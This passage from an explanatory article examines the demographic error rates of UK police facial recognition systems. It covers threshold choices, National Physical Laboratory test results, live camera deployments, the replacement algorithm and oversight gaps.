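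At 25,000 searches a month, that is about 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match. How much the police lost depends on how many of those matches were correct, which the two percentages cannot show. The acceptance-rate identity from the first section allows very different answers. Both of these scenarios fit the figures, assuming that the higher threshold produced no wrong matches:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
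|---|---|---|
| Searches for someone who is in the database | 15% | 50% |
| Correct-find rate, lower threshold | 99% | 99% |
| Correct-find rate, higher threshold | 92% | 28% |
| Wrong-match rate, lower threshold | 48% | 13% |

In the first scenario, which uses the laboratory's correct-find rates, almost all the lost leads pointed to the wrong person. In the second, most were correct, as might happen if poor CCTV stills gave real matches lower scores. The forces' complaint would be much stronger if they could show how often other evidence confirmed the extra leads.

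The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use. The Home Office's summary puts the correct-find rate at the operational setting at over 99%, which suggests a threshold of 0.8 or below. In the laboratory's test, the overall correct-find rate reached 99% only at those thresholds, where the gaps in wrong matches were large. The summary gives no wrong-match rates and says only that the algorithm is more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances".

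Responding to Wilding and Boffey, the Home Office said it took the findings seriously, had bought a new algorithm, and that people were involved at every step. Its summary adds that police treat a match as intelligence rather than evidence, and must look for other evidence before acting on it. By November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches. Nobody knows how many people the police had questioned because of a wrong match.

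The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was disappointing that the ICO had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

### A test of live cameras

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. A false positive affects the passer-by directly, because an officer may stop them. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, is suing the Metropolitan Police after cameras wrongly identified him. Wilding and Boffey report that Thompson says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

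The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested one such system on video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff. The same 401 volunteers had walked past the cameras among the crowds, about ten times each. The laboratory used a watchlist of 180,000 faces, far larger than police normally use, to produce enough errors to study.

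| Threshold | Correct finds: Asian | Correct finds: Black | Correct finds: white | False alerts: Asian | False alerts: Black | False alerts: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 95% | 96% | 92% | 0.71% | 3.52% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 93% | 93% | 90% | 0.20% | 1.71% | 0% |
| 55 | 91% | 91% | 88% | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0% |
| 63 | 85% | 84% | 81% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The pattern is similar to the one in the database search. At a threshold of 50, the groups' correct-find rates are within about 3 points of each other and do not differ significantly, but the differences in false alerts are statistically significant. Part of the difference in correct finds may come from the setting, since more Black volunteers attended on the day the system worked best.

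The laboratory calls a system equitable if any statistically significant difference between groups has negligible consequences for the people affected, so it does not require equal error rates. It considers false alerts generally more serious than missed identifications, and uses police guidance that fewer than 1 in 1,000 passers-by should cause a false alert. With a watchlist of 18,000 and a threshold of 50, the expected false-alert rate for Black women is about 1 in 375, so the system fails. With a watchlist of 1,800, the rate is about 1 in 3,700 and the system passes, although Black women are just as over-represented among the false alerts. This standard is a sensible way to limit the harm to each group, but it tolerates a large relative disparity as long as false alerts are rare.

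The laboratory also judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55, but the evidence for this is weak. There were only seven false alerts, and they involved just three people, a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The laboratory says this is too few to reveal a difference between groups. With a watchlist of 18,000, the expected rate for Black women would be about 1 in 1,200, just inside the limit, but this estimate is based on one volunteer.

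On a busy day, even a low false positive rate can affect several people. During one deployment on Oxford Street, about 38,000 people passed the cameras in eight hours. If the crowd resembled the volunteers, a watchlist of 18,000 would produce about 7 false alerts at a threshold of 55 and 20 at a threshold of 50.

The police's own account, Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, lists 50, 55 and 63 as the thresholds considered, but reports group differences only for 55 and 63, the two that passed. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

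### The replacement algorithm and the inspectorate's report

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from Idemia to replace the one in the Police National Database, and planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. The laboratory also tested this algorithm, and according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results, it can search accurately at settings with no significant variation between demographic groups.

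The words "at settings" matter because the old algorithm also had a setting with no significant gap in wrong matches. At that setting, it still found 97% of the people in the database when tested on the laboratory's photographs. If forces again find that the fairer setting produces too few leads, they may have the same dispute about the new software. The summary gives no error rates by group, so we cannot tell how quickly the gap would grow if the police lowered the threshold.

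A system with high overall accuracy can still produce false positives much more often for some groups than for others. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, cites a figure from the Federation of American Scientists. With the best system available in March 2025, false positives were 358 times as common among West African women older than 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Comparing such narrow groups will give a larger ratio than comparing broad ethnic groups, and the ratio doesn't show how common the errors are. The pattern by age was also different in the British database test, where wrong matches were most common for people in their twenties and rarest for those over 41.

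The Home Office has relied on human checks to stop wrong matches from doing harm, but the laboratory did not test those checks. Ministers therefore asked the police inspectorate to examine them and whether anyone had been or was likely to have been wrongfully arrested, according to a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The inspectorate reported in November 2026. CaraComp's account says that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without carrying out enough other checks. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so the people in them could still be wrongly matched.

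Police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. In about 216,000 searches, then, an officer had to decide whether a similar face belonged to the right person. The 74% is well above the 56% in the police chiefs' documents, though the two figures may be based on different ways of counting searches.

Police forces did not always record their use of face-matching software, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why. Without those records, nobody can work out how often wrong matches lead to questioning or arrest, or whether this happens more often to some groups. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government said it would legislate for an independent body with powers to monitor how police use these tools and to enforce standards.
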